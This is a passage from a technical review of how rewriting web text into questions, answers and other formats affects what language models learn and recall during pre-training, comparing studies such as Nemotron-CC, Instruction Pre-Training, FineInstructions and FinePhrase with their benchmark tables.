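Besides probing the model, Jang and colleagues took its internal state just before the answer in a prompt that worked and transplanted it into the prompt that failed. Accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%, so the model had already stored the capitals.

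The models in these experiments had a different problem from the one with Anya's employer. An invented capital appears in a one-sentence text, so there are no earlier sentences to link it to, and the model easily links it to its country but has trouble recalling it when prompted. With Anya, the model had linked the employer to the wrong things. Question-answer rewriting plausibly helps with both problems, but the benefit of practice in recalling facts should run out sooner, since a few examples help a lot and web text already contains some. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, scored 60% on the prompt where Pythia scored 0% without practice.

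### Tests on real documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, studied the same question using real text. They took Llama-2, after its ordinary pre-training, and trained it further on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about events and works of 2023, most of which were too recent for it to know. Each article came with about five model-written questions. They tested Llama-2 on questions about 256 films, and had another 1,720 film articles with questions available for training. Scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference answer exactly.

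| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then questions about the other films | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and questions about the other films, mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Other films' articles and questions, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The second row shows that the gap between recitation and extraction also occurs outside invented biographies. The 7B model had trained on the test articles until its perplexity on them was about 1, so it could recite them, but it answered barely a quarter of the questions correctly. This score is still well above the near-zero extraction in Part 3.1, presumably because Llama-2's original training data included many questions and answers.

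Questions helped much more when they came early. The 7B model's score rose to 48.1 when it trained first on questions alone, then on questions with their articles, and finally on the test articles. Training on the other films' articles without their questions gave 26.9, so the gain did not come from the extra articles. The benefit also carried over between subjects. With questions and articles on topics other than film, the 7B model scored 36.9 on the films, against 23.6 for the usual order. The gain was smaller on 93 questions that people had typed into Google, where the score rose from 21.5 to 29.0.

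These experiments still differ from pre-training in an important way, because the 7B model read each test article ten times in quick succession. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pre-training of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented entities ten times, 100 updates apart. Identical copies raised the probability of the right words more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot them faster, and the two ended up at about the same level. Rewording therefore helped much less than Part 3.1 would suggest. However, the test had the model complete sentences rather than answer questions, so it may have missed some of the benefit.

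Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, suggest that the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text a model learns from at each update. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048. In a large batch, unrelated text surrounds the new facts and keeps the model from overfitting to one wording. Paraphrases have the same effect, so they add less when batches are large.

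Lee and colleagues tested this with 36 papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for OLMo-2, a later version of the model, to have seen. They compared paraphrases with more thorough rewrites: a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers for each document. Resuming the 7B model's own pre-training at a batch size of 1,024, and holding constant the number of tokens about the documents, they got these scores on multiple-choice questions:

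| Text added | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and thorough rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Thorough rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

At a realistic batch size, thorough rewrites raised scores by several points, while paraphrases barely helped. The 1B model gained little from the thorough rewrites, but their advantage grew with model size. In a separate comparison, blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers performed about equally well, and a mixture did slightly better. This is evidence against a special role for questions, at least for a model that has already had most of its pre-training. The runs lasted only 100 updates.

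### Common facts and rare ones

The web already states well-known facts in many different ways, as the five biographies did for facts about Anya. Thousands of pages give Lincoln's birthplace in different words and contexts, whereas an obscure fact may appear on only one page. If the findings of Part 3.1 apply to large models, those models can probably store many rare facts that they cannot produce when asked.

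Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found roughly this pattern in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to that fact and asked it to supply what came next. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but the strongest models could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as large a share of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages as from the most-viewed fifth (94.5% against 99.5%), but it recalled a much smaller share of those it had stored (63.3% against 84.6%).

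The two tests resemble the probes of Part 3.1, since one supplies the surrounding text and the other little more than a name. The resemblance is only loose, because nobody outside the companies knows how often or in what words these facts appeared in training. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant difference between questions that kept close to the article's wording and questions that did not. Practice with questions may therefore add little for models this strong, and rewriting would have to help mainly by presenting rare facts in more varied contexts. Calderon and colleagues mention question-answer pairs in pre-training as a possible remedy but did not test it.

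Rarity causes a second problem, which rewriting could also reduce. In the OLMo experiments of Chang and colleagues, each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability the model gave it, but the gain then faded. They infer that if the encounters are too far apart, each gain fades before the next and the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Rewriting an obscure page five times gives the model five more encounters with its facts. When rewriting improves recall of rare facts, some of the improvement may therefore come simply from repetition.

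The result closest to a production setting has this problem too. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a team at NVIDIA used a model to turn statements from Wikipedia into short-answer and multiple-choice questions. They added these to the last 100 billion tokens of training of a smaller model in the family. The smaller model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 40.24 to 50.16, a large gain on facts that were very probably already in its training data. But the team had converted SimpleQA to multiple choice, so the training text matched the test in both format and subject. They also report no comparison with training on the same statements as prose.

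*WRAP++* tests recall without multiple-choice options. It counts a SimpleQA question as answered if at least one of 128 attempts is correct, so the score measures whether the model can produce the fact at all. After further training on WRAP-style rewrites of Wikipedia, OLMo-3 7B's score rose from 34.76% to 39.55% and the 32B model's from 42.35% to 44.43%.

### What rewording leaves unsolved

In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models that could answer direct questions almost perfectly could also use the same facts in other ways. The models failed most clearly at reverse lookup, which means identifying a person from facts about them. When asked who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, they almost never named Anya, even after training on five reworded and shuffled biographies. Accuracy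 improved only when the biographies gave some of the facts before the name.

When the team mixed reverse questions about half of the people into training from the start, accuracy on reverse questions about the other half stayed near zero, although the same method had worked well for direct questions. A rewriting project therefore needs a reversed version of each fact. Question-answer rewriting can easily supply one, but only if the prompt calls for it. For example, the rewritten text could include both "When did the county put up the ferry house at Tarn Ness?" and "Which building at Tarn Ness did the county put up in 1874?"

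The problem is less absolute in large models. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%. In later tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse without reasoning first. Letting it reason before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when they were multiple-choice, so these models seem to store the connection but have trouble producing the answer.

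Models also did poorly at classifying and comparing facts they could recall. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, a model that could recall everyone's birth month correctly classified it as even or odd only about 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Allen-Zhu and Li also ranked the 100 majors arbitrarily and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked one. With 50,000 people in training, the model scored 53.9%, barely above chance. When it wrote down the two majors before comparing them, it scored 99.6%. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone, because the month and day always came first in the training text.

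Models that reason before they answer now routinely write the fact down first, so this weakness matters less than it did in 2023, but it still limits what to expect from rewriting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating a single statement with using varied restatements and question-answer pairs, in Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. With repetition, accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Varied text cut that gap to 3 or 4 points. The models did well on recall and paraphrase questions, but they did not consistently improve at applying or combining the facts.

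## Choosing the form of the questions and answers

WRAP's question-answer prompt left nearly every choice to the rewriting model, including what to ask. Later projects specify much more. A developer has to choose the kinds of question, and whether the pairs should follow their passage (attached pairs) or make sense without it (standalone pairs). The rewriting model can invent the questions, or the developer can base them on what people have asked chatbots and search engines.

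If the passage is attached to the question and answer, the model can predict the answer by finding it in the preceding text, so it practises reading. Without the passage, the model has to remember the answer, so it practises knowledge extraction, which models trained on single biographies did very badly. This suggests that standalone pairs would help more with recall and attached pairs with reading comprehension, but the experiments only partly support this.

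### One passage in four forms

The paragraph about the ferry house at Tarn Ness can illustrate the main options. Attached pairs come after the full passage, so they can be short and need not name the building:

> … Parking is free, bring boots!!
>
> Who lived there until 1931? Ferrymen.
>
> Is the roof slate? No, it is turf.

An FAQ replaces the passage. It normally moves from basic questions to more detailed ones, and each answer has to stand on its own:

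> What is the ferry house at Tarn Ness? It is a house with slate walls and a turf roof that the county built in 1874 for the man who rowed passengers across the inlet.
>
> How long did ferrymen live in the ferry house? They lived there until the road bridge opened in 1931.

A third option is to arrange the facts in a table and ask one question about it:

| The ferry house at Tarn Ness | |
|---|---|
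| Built | 1874, by the county |
| Ferrymen lived there until | 1931 |
| Walls | Slate |
| Roof | Turf |

> For how long did the house serve ferrymen? For 57 years, from 1874 to 1931.

The answer takes a subtraction, and the number 57 is nowhere in the passage. Finally, an instruction and response can start from a request by someone who has never heard of Tarn Ness:

> Why would someone choose a turf roof over a slate one? At Tarn Ness, the walls are slate but the roof is turf, because the winter gales kept taking slate roofs off.

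This response copies the passage almost word for word, which protects it from invented facts. But it also keeps the passage's gaps, and a reader can no longer tell which building the walls belong to.

### The Diverse QA prompt

The best-known question-answer prompt after WRAP's comes from NVIDIA, where Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, used it on high-quality web pages. The prompt, called "Diverse QA pairs", lists six kinds of question. Applied to the ferry house, they might look like this:

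| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did ferrymen still live in the house in 1940? No. |
| Open-ended | Who built the ferry house? The county. |
| Multiple-choice | What is the roof made of? A) Slate B) Turf C) Tin. Answer: B) Turf. |
| Comparison | Which came first, the ferry house or the road bridge? The ferry house. |
| Reading comprehension | What suggests that the walk is muddy? The advice to bring boots. |
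| Problem-solving | If a ferryman moved in at 30 when the house was new, when did he turn 60? In 1904. |

Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, wrote up to eight question-and-answer pairs for each segment of text, with instructions to focus on facts and concrete details. Each segment was less than 1,000 tokens long, counting the prompt. A script then shuffled the pairs, kept a number that depended on the segment's length, and appended them to the segment. The team turned 451 billion tokens of source text into 500 billion tokens in this format, more than they got from any of their other prompts, presumably because the count includes the source segments. If so, most of the tokens a model trains on in this format are still raw text.

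Two features of the prompt make its results harder to interpret. The multiple-choice questions have the same layout as tests such as MMLU. For example, one of the team's sample questions is about whether flossing can prevent cavities or gum disease, and its four lettered options include "both" and "neither". The team also asked the rewriting model for "the correct answers" without telling it to stay within the text, though they forbade additions in their prompts for condensing a page and for extracting its knowledge. The model could therefore answer from its own knowledge, which is the concern Yu and Xiong raised.

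Su and colleagues did not test the Diverse QA output separately from their other changes. They suggested that their rewritten text as a whole improved results because it supplies fresh tokens and because its styles may teach specific abilities, such as question answering, or let a model absorb knowledge more efficiently.

### Ten kinds of training text compared

Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, compared the Diverse QA prompt with others under the same conditions. The study led to FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens. They tried prompts from earlier projects and four of their own: an FAQ, a step-by-step tutorial, a table followed by one question, and a mathematical word problem with a worked solution.

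For each prompt, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, rewrote pages from FineWeb-HQ, which contains the FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 4 or 5 on its five-point scale. The team then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half raw FineWeb-HQ. They tested it on 12 benchmarks, with three worked examples before each question. The average score gives equal weight to six categories of benchmarks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics.

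| Training text | Average | SQuAD | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FineWeb-HQ | 11.82 | 34.5 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| Raw DCLM | 13.77 | 42.6 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Knowledge extraction (textbook-like prose) | 11.81 | 34.5 | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 | 42.9 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 | 43.3 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | 45.5 | 21.3 | 7.7 |
| FAQ | 14.45 | 50.2 | 21.6 | 7.7 |
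| Diverse QA | 14.58 | 51.7 | 21.6 | 7.5 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 | 47.4 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Math problem | 15.31 | 53.8 | 20.7 | 7.7 |

SQuAD tests the ability to answer questions about a short passage. The team seems to have rescaled the scores so that guessing gives about zero, instead of the 25% it would give on HellaSwag as a plain percentage.

Niklaus and colleagues compare everything with DCLM, the best raw corpus they tried. That comparison is useful to a developer choosing a corpus, but FineWeb-HQ is a better baseline for measuring the effect of rewriting, because it supplied both the source documents and the raw half of the mixture. FineWeb-HQ scored 11.82. Diverse QA scored 2.8 points higher and the Wikipedia style 1.3 points higher, while knowledge extraction did not improve on it.

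The choice of baseline also affects how much rewriting appears to lower scores. The team reports that the new formats fall behind DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and attributes this to the loss of variety in rewritten text. In these runs, however, the shortfall seems to come from FineWeb-HQ rather than from the rewriting. Raw FineWeb-HQ scored 7.5 on HellaSwag and 5.7 on PIQA, while the mixtures with the four new formats scored 7.4 to 7.7 and 5.9 to 6.1.

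The ranking of the better formats is uncertain. The team later trained models of four sizes with different random seeds, on raw FineWeb-HQ and on its mixture with tables. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.22 to 0.49 for the raw text and 0.16 to 0.20 for the mixture, so the differences between the tutorial, the FAQ and Diverse QA are too small to interpret. The math format's lead is larger, but the table format did better when a different model rewrote the text for FinePhrase.

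SQuAD also has a large effect on the averages. It counts for only a twelfth of the total, but scores on it vary far more than scores on the other tests. It accounts for 0.76 points of Diverse QA's 0.81-point lead over DCLM, and for about 1.4 points of its 2.8-point lead over FineWeb-HQ. Diverse QA's lead over the Wikipedia style depends less on SQuAD. It falls only from 1.4 points to 1.0 if DROP, the other reading test, is the sole measure of reading comprehension. WRAP ranked the two styles in the same order, with older raw text and a different rewriting model.

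### Instruction Pre-Training

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, took the kinds of question from existing datasets instead of describing them in a prompt. Their procedure produces attached pairs:

1. Collect datasets in which questions or tasks come with a passage. The team used several dozen, covering encyclopedia articles, fiction, news, school exams and social media. In one of them, a child describes the clubs at school, and the questions include "What club does Helen like?"
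2. Fine-tune a model to write the pairs when it sees only the passage. The team used Mistral-7B. Each training sequence strings together several passages from the same dataset, so the model learns to keep to one type of question within a sequence.
3. Run this model over web pages in rounds. In the second round it sees a page and its pairs from the first round before it reads a new page, and so tends to write similar questions. It writes about five pairs per page.
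4. Join the two pages, each followed by its pairs, into one training document.
5. Mix these documents with raw text. The team rewrote 40 million of 200 million pages from RefinedWeb, which gave 200 million pairs, or about 10 billion tokens. They also added the original datasets, which contain 0.2 billion tokens, and repeated them four times.

The joined documents resemble prompts with worked examples. The trained model can do well on the second set of questions by using the pattern in the first set, as testers expect it to when a prompt includes sample questions and answers.

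The team trained models with 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They tested the models on six question sets, with five worked examples in the prompt, and on three tests in which the model picks the likelier text without any examples.

| Model and training text | Six question tests | Three completion tests |
|---|---|---|
| 500M, raw text | 39.0 | 57.4 |
| 500M, raw text and the original datasets | 38.3 | 56.6 |
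| 500M, Instruction Pre-Training | 41.3 | 57.3 |
| 1.3B, raw text | 42.5 | 60.9 |
| 1.3B, Instruction Pre-Training | 43.9 | 61.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the question tests. The control with the original datasets shows what a developer gets without rewriting anything. It looks bad in the table only because its score on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, fell by 11 points. On the other five question tests, the small model averaged 35.3 with raw text, 36.6 with the datasets added and 37.1 with the full method. Most of the gain on those tests therefore came from less than a billion tokens of existing exercises, and the 200 million new pairs added half a point. These are single runs of a small model, and the BoolQ drop may be noise, but the comparison is not evidence that the model learned many facts from the rewritten pages.

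A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues continued training Llama 3 8B on biomedical abstracts or financial news, mixed with general instruction data, and tested it on five tasks in each field.

| Text added to the general instructions | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| Raw domain text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| Domain text with pairs, one page at a time | 58.5 | 73.1 |
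| Domain text with pairs, several pages joined | 61.3 | 74.7 |

The question-and-answer pairs helped only when the team joined several pages that had similar questions. If the benefit came from learning the contents of the abstracts and news stories, single pages with pairs should have helped too. Practice at using worked examples is a more likely explanation, since seven of the ten tests had such examples in the prompt.

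Cheng and colleagues report that human evaluators and GPT-4 both judged about a quarter of the responses in the general corpus to be wrong. The models improved anyway, which would make sense if they were mainly learning how to respond to a question.

### FineInstructions

Questions in academic datasets are rather unlike what people ask a chatbot. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) therefore started from real requests and looked for web pages that could answer them. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to generate sample outputs for the main steps, then trained much smaller models on these samples to do the work at scale.

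1. Collect requests. The team gathered about 21.5 million from Stack Exchange, Reddit, search engines, logs of conversations with chatbots, and other sources. They removed harmful requests and those that overlapped with common tests.
2. Turn each request into a template. A model with one billion parameters replaces the specific parts with descriptions of what could go there. A question about one illness becomes "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" The same model also describes the kind of document that could answer the request. This step gave about 18 million templates.
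3. Match templates to documents. The team trained a model to give a document and the description of a suitable template similar embeddings. It produces one embedding for the whole document and five for successive parts of it, so that the questions do not all concern the opening. Among the templates above a similarity threshold, the program draws six at random, with weights that keep the mix of simple and complex requests close to that in real chat logs.
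4. Fill in the template and write the answer. A model with three billion parameters does both. It may rephrase slightly or add an opening phrase, but at least 80% of the answer has to be copied from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the first and last few words of a long excerpt, and a script fills in the rest.
5. Filter the pairs. A separate judge model scores each one from 1 to 5 for how well the answer addresses the request, and the team keeps those with a score of at least 4.

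The team keeps as many of the remaining pairs as fit within the length of the original document, about three on average. The pairs are standalone and replace the document.

One example starts from a mailing-list message in which a woman with diabetes defends her flossing habits. The procedure turned it into a question about the effects of diabetes. The answer says the disease is "often accompied by severe periodontal disease", copying the message's spelling mistake. Copying keeps an answer close to its source but doesn't ensure that the answer is good. This one leaves out the argument about flossing, but it treats a remark about teeth as a general answer about diabetes.

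The procedure produced about 1.08 billion pairs from NVIDIA's raw web pages, using 4.3 million different templates. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the pairs. The sources of the templates are less varied. Half of the pairs use templates from a collection of search-engine questions, and another 27% use templates from Reddit. FineInstructions consists largely of factual questions and answers. By the team's own rough classification, only 6% of the pairs set a task, such as writing a critique, and 11% require reasoning.

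The main comparison used models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained once on about 300 billion tokens. The team tested them on MixEval, a selection of questions from well-known benchmarks. Each model wrote out its answers, and GPT-5 mini compared them with the correct ones. For AlpacaEval, a set of realistic requests, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two models' responses.

| Training text | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | AlpacaEval: responses lost to FineInstructions |
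|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 24.0 | 17.1 | 63.6% |
| WRAP-style rephrasing | 22.8 | 18.4 | 65.1% |
| Diverse QA | 27.1 | 18.9 | 76.1% |
| All of NVIDIA's rewriting prompts | 24.5 | 16.7 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | n/a |

The WRAP row evidently refers to WRAP's Wikipedia-style prompt, the one NVIDIA adopted, so it is not a result for WRAP's question-answer style. The team also trained models for four epochs on the corpus of about 23 billion tokens that Cheng and colleagues had released. These models scored 17.8 on MixEval with raw text, 19.8 with Instruction Pre-Training and 31.7 with FineInstructions.

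Diverse QA came second on MixEval, ahead of raw text, but did worst on AlpacaEval, where even the model trained on raw text did better against FineInstructions. The Diverse QA prompt produces brief answers to factual questions, and a model trained on them may respond poorly to a request for advice. A developer therefore has to decide what the base model is for before choosing a form.

The filter in the last step mainly affected the style of the responses. On the larger corpus, leaving it out changed the MixEval score from 33.0 to 33.3, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model trained on filtered pairs 61.4% of the time. On the smaller corpus, GPT-4 Turbo slightly preferred the model trained on unfiltered pairs.

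### Denser facts, varied tasks or closeness to the tests

Patel and colleagues argue that ordinary pre-training wastes effort on page footers and other noise, and that training on pairs directs that effort toward useful content. If this is the main reason for their gains, a model trained on pairs should recall more facts than one trained on raw text. TriviaQA, which makes up a third of MixEval, tests this most directly because its questions require facts from memory. On the large corpus, the raw-text model scored 20.4 and the FineInstructions model 20.9. Diverse QA scored higher than both, at 23.0, although its pairs come with their passages. On the smaller corpus, FineInstructions scored 13.2 against 3.2 for raw text, but the raw-text model may have been trained on too little text to learn to answer questions.

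The Hugging Face results are also hard to explain by density. Knowledge extraction, which drops everything except useful facts, was the worst prompt in the study. Summaries, lists of key facts and condensed versions all averaged between 13.0 and 13.2, below every question format. A prompt that continued the page in the same style, without condensing anything, did better than any of these, with 13.73. The comparison is slightly unfair to short formats, because Niklaus and colleagues repeated rewritten text when a prompt produced too little of it. Still, if dense facts were the main benefit, at least one of the condensing prompts should have come near the top.

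The similarity between the formats and the tests explains more of the pattern. In the Hugging Face study, math problems gave the best score of any format on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, and tables gave the best score on a test of questions about tables. Both formats, like the FAQ and Diverse QA, also raised SQuAD scores well above those for raw text. The team warns against mistaking a closer match to the benchmarks' format for better training data.

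This effect is even larger in the FineInstructions scores, where MMLU and DROP account for nearly two thirds of the lead over raw text on the large corpus.

| Part of MixEval | Raw text | Diverse QA | FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20.4 | 23.0 | 20.9 |
| MMLU | 28.0 | 33.5 | 45.2 |
| DROP | 13.6 | 19.9 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag | 23.7 | 28.9 | 37.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.8 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
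| ARC | 20.9 | 40.7 | 49.5 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the raw-text model scored close to chance. It may well have learned some of the answers but failed to choose an option, since nothing in its training had taught it to respond to an instruction. The results for other model sizes support this. A FineInstructions model with only 300 million parameters scored 31.9 on MixEval, almost as high as a raw-text model with 7 billion (33.0). The small model is very unlikely to have learned nearly as much as one over twenty times its size. It was probably much better at giving the sort of answer that the test rewards.

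The effect is broader than practice at a particular test format, however. Patel and colleagues point out that Diverse QA and Instruction Pre-Training resemble academic tests more closely than their own data does, yet gained much less. The clearest case is DROP, which consists of questions about a passage. Attached pairs provide practice in exactly this task, but Diverse QA raised the score by 6 points and FineInstructions by 24. Tutorials are also hard to explain by format practice alone, because they contain no questions and did almost as well as FAQs in the Hugging Face study.

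Varied tasks could explain these exceptions. Cheng and colleagues believe that practising many tasks during pre-training makes a model better at new ones, as happens in instruction tuning, and FineInstructions has by far the most varied requests. But FineInstructions also has standalone pairs, longer answers, a filter and no raw text, while the Diverse QA model probably spent most of its training on raw passages. An experiment could isolate the effect of variety by changing only the number of templates and keeping the documents and answer style fixed. The same kind of experiment could settle whether standalone pairs are better than attached ones, which none of these studies tested directly.

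The 33.0 for FineInstructions also cannot be compared directly with the 15.31 for math problems, because the two papers used different kinds of tests. Niklaus and colleagues used short-answer tests, broadly of the kind that compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Patel and colleagues consider such tests unsuitable for their models, which tend to write long responses and so give short ones a low probability. They also did not report perplexity, and concede that raw text probably does better on it.

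Most developers need to know whether the advantage lasts after instruction tuning, which would teach any of these models how to respond. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a small scale by tuning their two 500-million-parameter models on the same instruction data and tracking the MMLU scores. Both models started at about the score for guessing, but the one pre-trained with pairs soon moved ahead and kept improving. Pre-training with pairs therefore seems to have made later tuning more effective, at least for a model of this size. Patel and colleagues compared their models only before instruction tuning, when the raw-text model was at its greatest disadvantage.

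## Choosing which documents to rewrite

Rewriting a whole crawl is expensive, so most developers rewrite only part of it. They usually score each page with a small model called a quality classifier, then rewrite either the high-scoring pages or the low-scoring pages they would otherwise discard. Developers will train on the high-scoring pages anyway, so rewriting those is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than repeating the originals would. Rewriting the low-scoring pages is worthwhile only if adding the rewrites is better than leaving those pages out.

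Pages that quality filters reject may still be worth rewriting. A classifier trained to find educational text would probably give the paragraph about the ferry house at Tarn Ness a low score because it mentions the weekend walk and the parking, yet that page could be the only source of its facts about the house. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for text and images, argues for rewriting such pages because quality filters discard the little-seen pages where rare facts concentrate.

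### Nemotron-CC

Su and colleagues did both. Their dataset, Nemotron-CC, contains 4.4 trillion tokens of raw text from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 1.9 trillion tokens of rewrites. They wanted enough text for training runs of 15 trillion tokens, for which the existing collections were too small. About 80% of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 1 trillion and 0.2 trillion distinct tokens. Su and colleagues built and sorted their raw text as follows:

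1. Extract more text from each page. The team changed the program that pulls text out of HTML and stopped applying hand-written filters to highly rated pages, because those filters were removing 18% of the high-quality tokens. In a test on 13 snapshots, the new program without any filters yielded 57% more high-quality tokens.
2. Score every page with three classifiers. Two of them estimate educational value, and the team trained them on scores from two large language models. The third is DCLM's, whose developers trained it to recognise instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It therefore favours text that already answers questions.
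3. Rank the pages by each classifier and cut each ranking into 20 buckets of equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A page keeps the highest of its three bucket numbers, so it reaches the top bucket if any one classifier places it in the best 5%.
4. Group the buckets into five tiers by their effect on test scores. The team took a partly trained model with eight billion parameters and continued its training for 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from the bucket under test. The top bucket did far better than the rest, while buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed.

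| Tier | Buckets | Raw tokens | Share | Rewritten as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 billion | 12.6% | Questions and answers, Wikipedia style, three condensed forms |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 billion | 11.5% | Not rewritten |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 billion | 46.2% | Not rewritten |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 billion | 20.4% | Not rewritten |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 billion | 9.2% | Wikipedia style |

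Low-tier pages had more noise and errors, so the team had the rewriting model restate them in clean prose, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. The team rewrote high-tier pages, which were already well written, to get more distinct text from them. These 451 billion tokens of pages yielded 500 billion tokens of Diverse QA text and 373 billion in Wikipedia style. The condensed forms added 304 billion tokens of textbook-like prose, 203 billion of fact lists and 158 billion of shortened passages. The team left out the three middle tiers, 78% of the raw text, for lack of time and computing resources.

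### Selection against rewriting

Su and colleagues first trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The dataset under test supplied 73% of the tokens, and the rest were the same for every model. Models scored 53.4 on MMLU with DCLM, 53.0 with the full Nemotron-CC and 59.0 with a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC. That subset has 1.1 trillion tokens, about half from top-rated raw pages and half from question-answer text. Average scores over ten tests were 57.0 with DCLM, 57.8 with the full Nemotron-CC and 60.1 with the subset. Although the full Nemotron-CC only roughly matched DCLM, it has about four times as many distinct raw tokens, so it should hold up better in a longer run.

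For the longer run, the team trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number. The team's model scored 70.3 on MMLU against Llama's 65.3. Its average lead across ten tests was only half a point (64.7 against 64.2), and Llama was ahead on six of them. Nemotron-CC supplied a little under half of the tokens, and the rest also differed from Meta's data. The team lists only the top three tiers as sources for this run, so the rewritten low-tier pages were apparently not used. The result shows that the whole recipe works well, but not how much the rewriting contributed.

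A set of four smaller experiments comes closer. Each again used eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

| Crawl text in training | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages, including the low tier | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| The same, with the low tier rewritten | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| Raw pages, with eight copies of the high-quality ones and fewer of the others | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| The same, with rewrites in place of four of the eight copies | 56.7 | 53.6 |

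The first and third rows differ only in which raw pages the model is trained on and how often. This change raised the average by 3.3 points and MMLU by 5.2. Rewriting poor pages added 1.5 points to the average, with the largest gain on CommonsenseQA (36.9 to 41.6). But MMLU fell by about a point, and the team suspects that the rewrites introduced some misinformation. Rewriting good pages added 0.9 points on average and almost nothing on MMLU.

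These results are not enough to conclude that poor pages are the better ones to rewrite, because the baselines differ in strength. The first row is an easy baseline because it keeps low-tier pages that most developers would throw away, and the team did not test dropping them. The third row is much harder to beat, since by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, eight copies of a text are about as useful as fresh text 6.6 times its length. Each result also comes from a single run, so a one-point difference could be partly luck.

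The high-quality subset's score of 59.0 is harder to explain. In another comparison, on 13 snapshots, Su and colleagues trained only on pages that a classifier had rated highly. Pages that DCLM's classifier picked from NVIDIA's extracted text gave an MMLU score of 56.0, 2.6 points above the DCLM dataset. Combining three classifiers raised the score only to 56.4, though it increased the share of tokens that passed from 11% to 25%. The remaining 2.6 points of the subset's lead may well come from the question-answer text, especially since it includes MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. But the subset also drew on all 99 snapshots and apparently used a stricter cut, keeping about the best eighth of the tokens rather than the best quarter. A run on the same raw pages without the question-answer text would have separated these effects, but the team doesn't report one.

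### Poor pages as a source

Niklaus and colleagues tested source quality more directly. Their good pages were those of FineWeb-HQ, and their poor ones were pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0 or 1. A small model rewrote both kinds as tutorials, so these runs do not test question-answer rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues otherwise kept the set-up of their comparison of forms, and report these average scores:

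| Raw text | Raw text only | Half rewritten good pages | Half rewritten poor pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good FineWeb pages | 11.82 | 14.30 | 12.99 |
| DCLM | 13.77 | 14.32 | 12.62 |
| Poor FineWeb pages | 8.83 | 13.61 | 9.63 |

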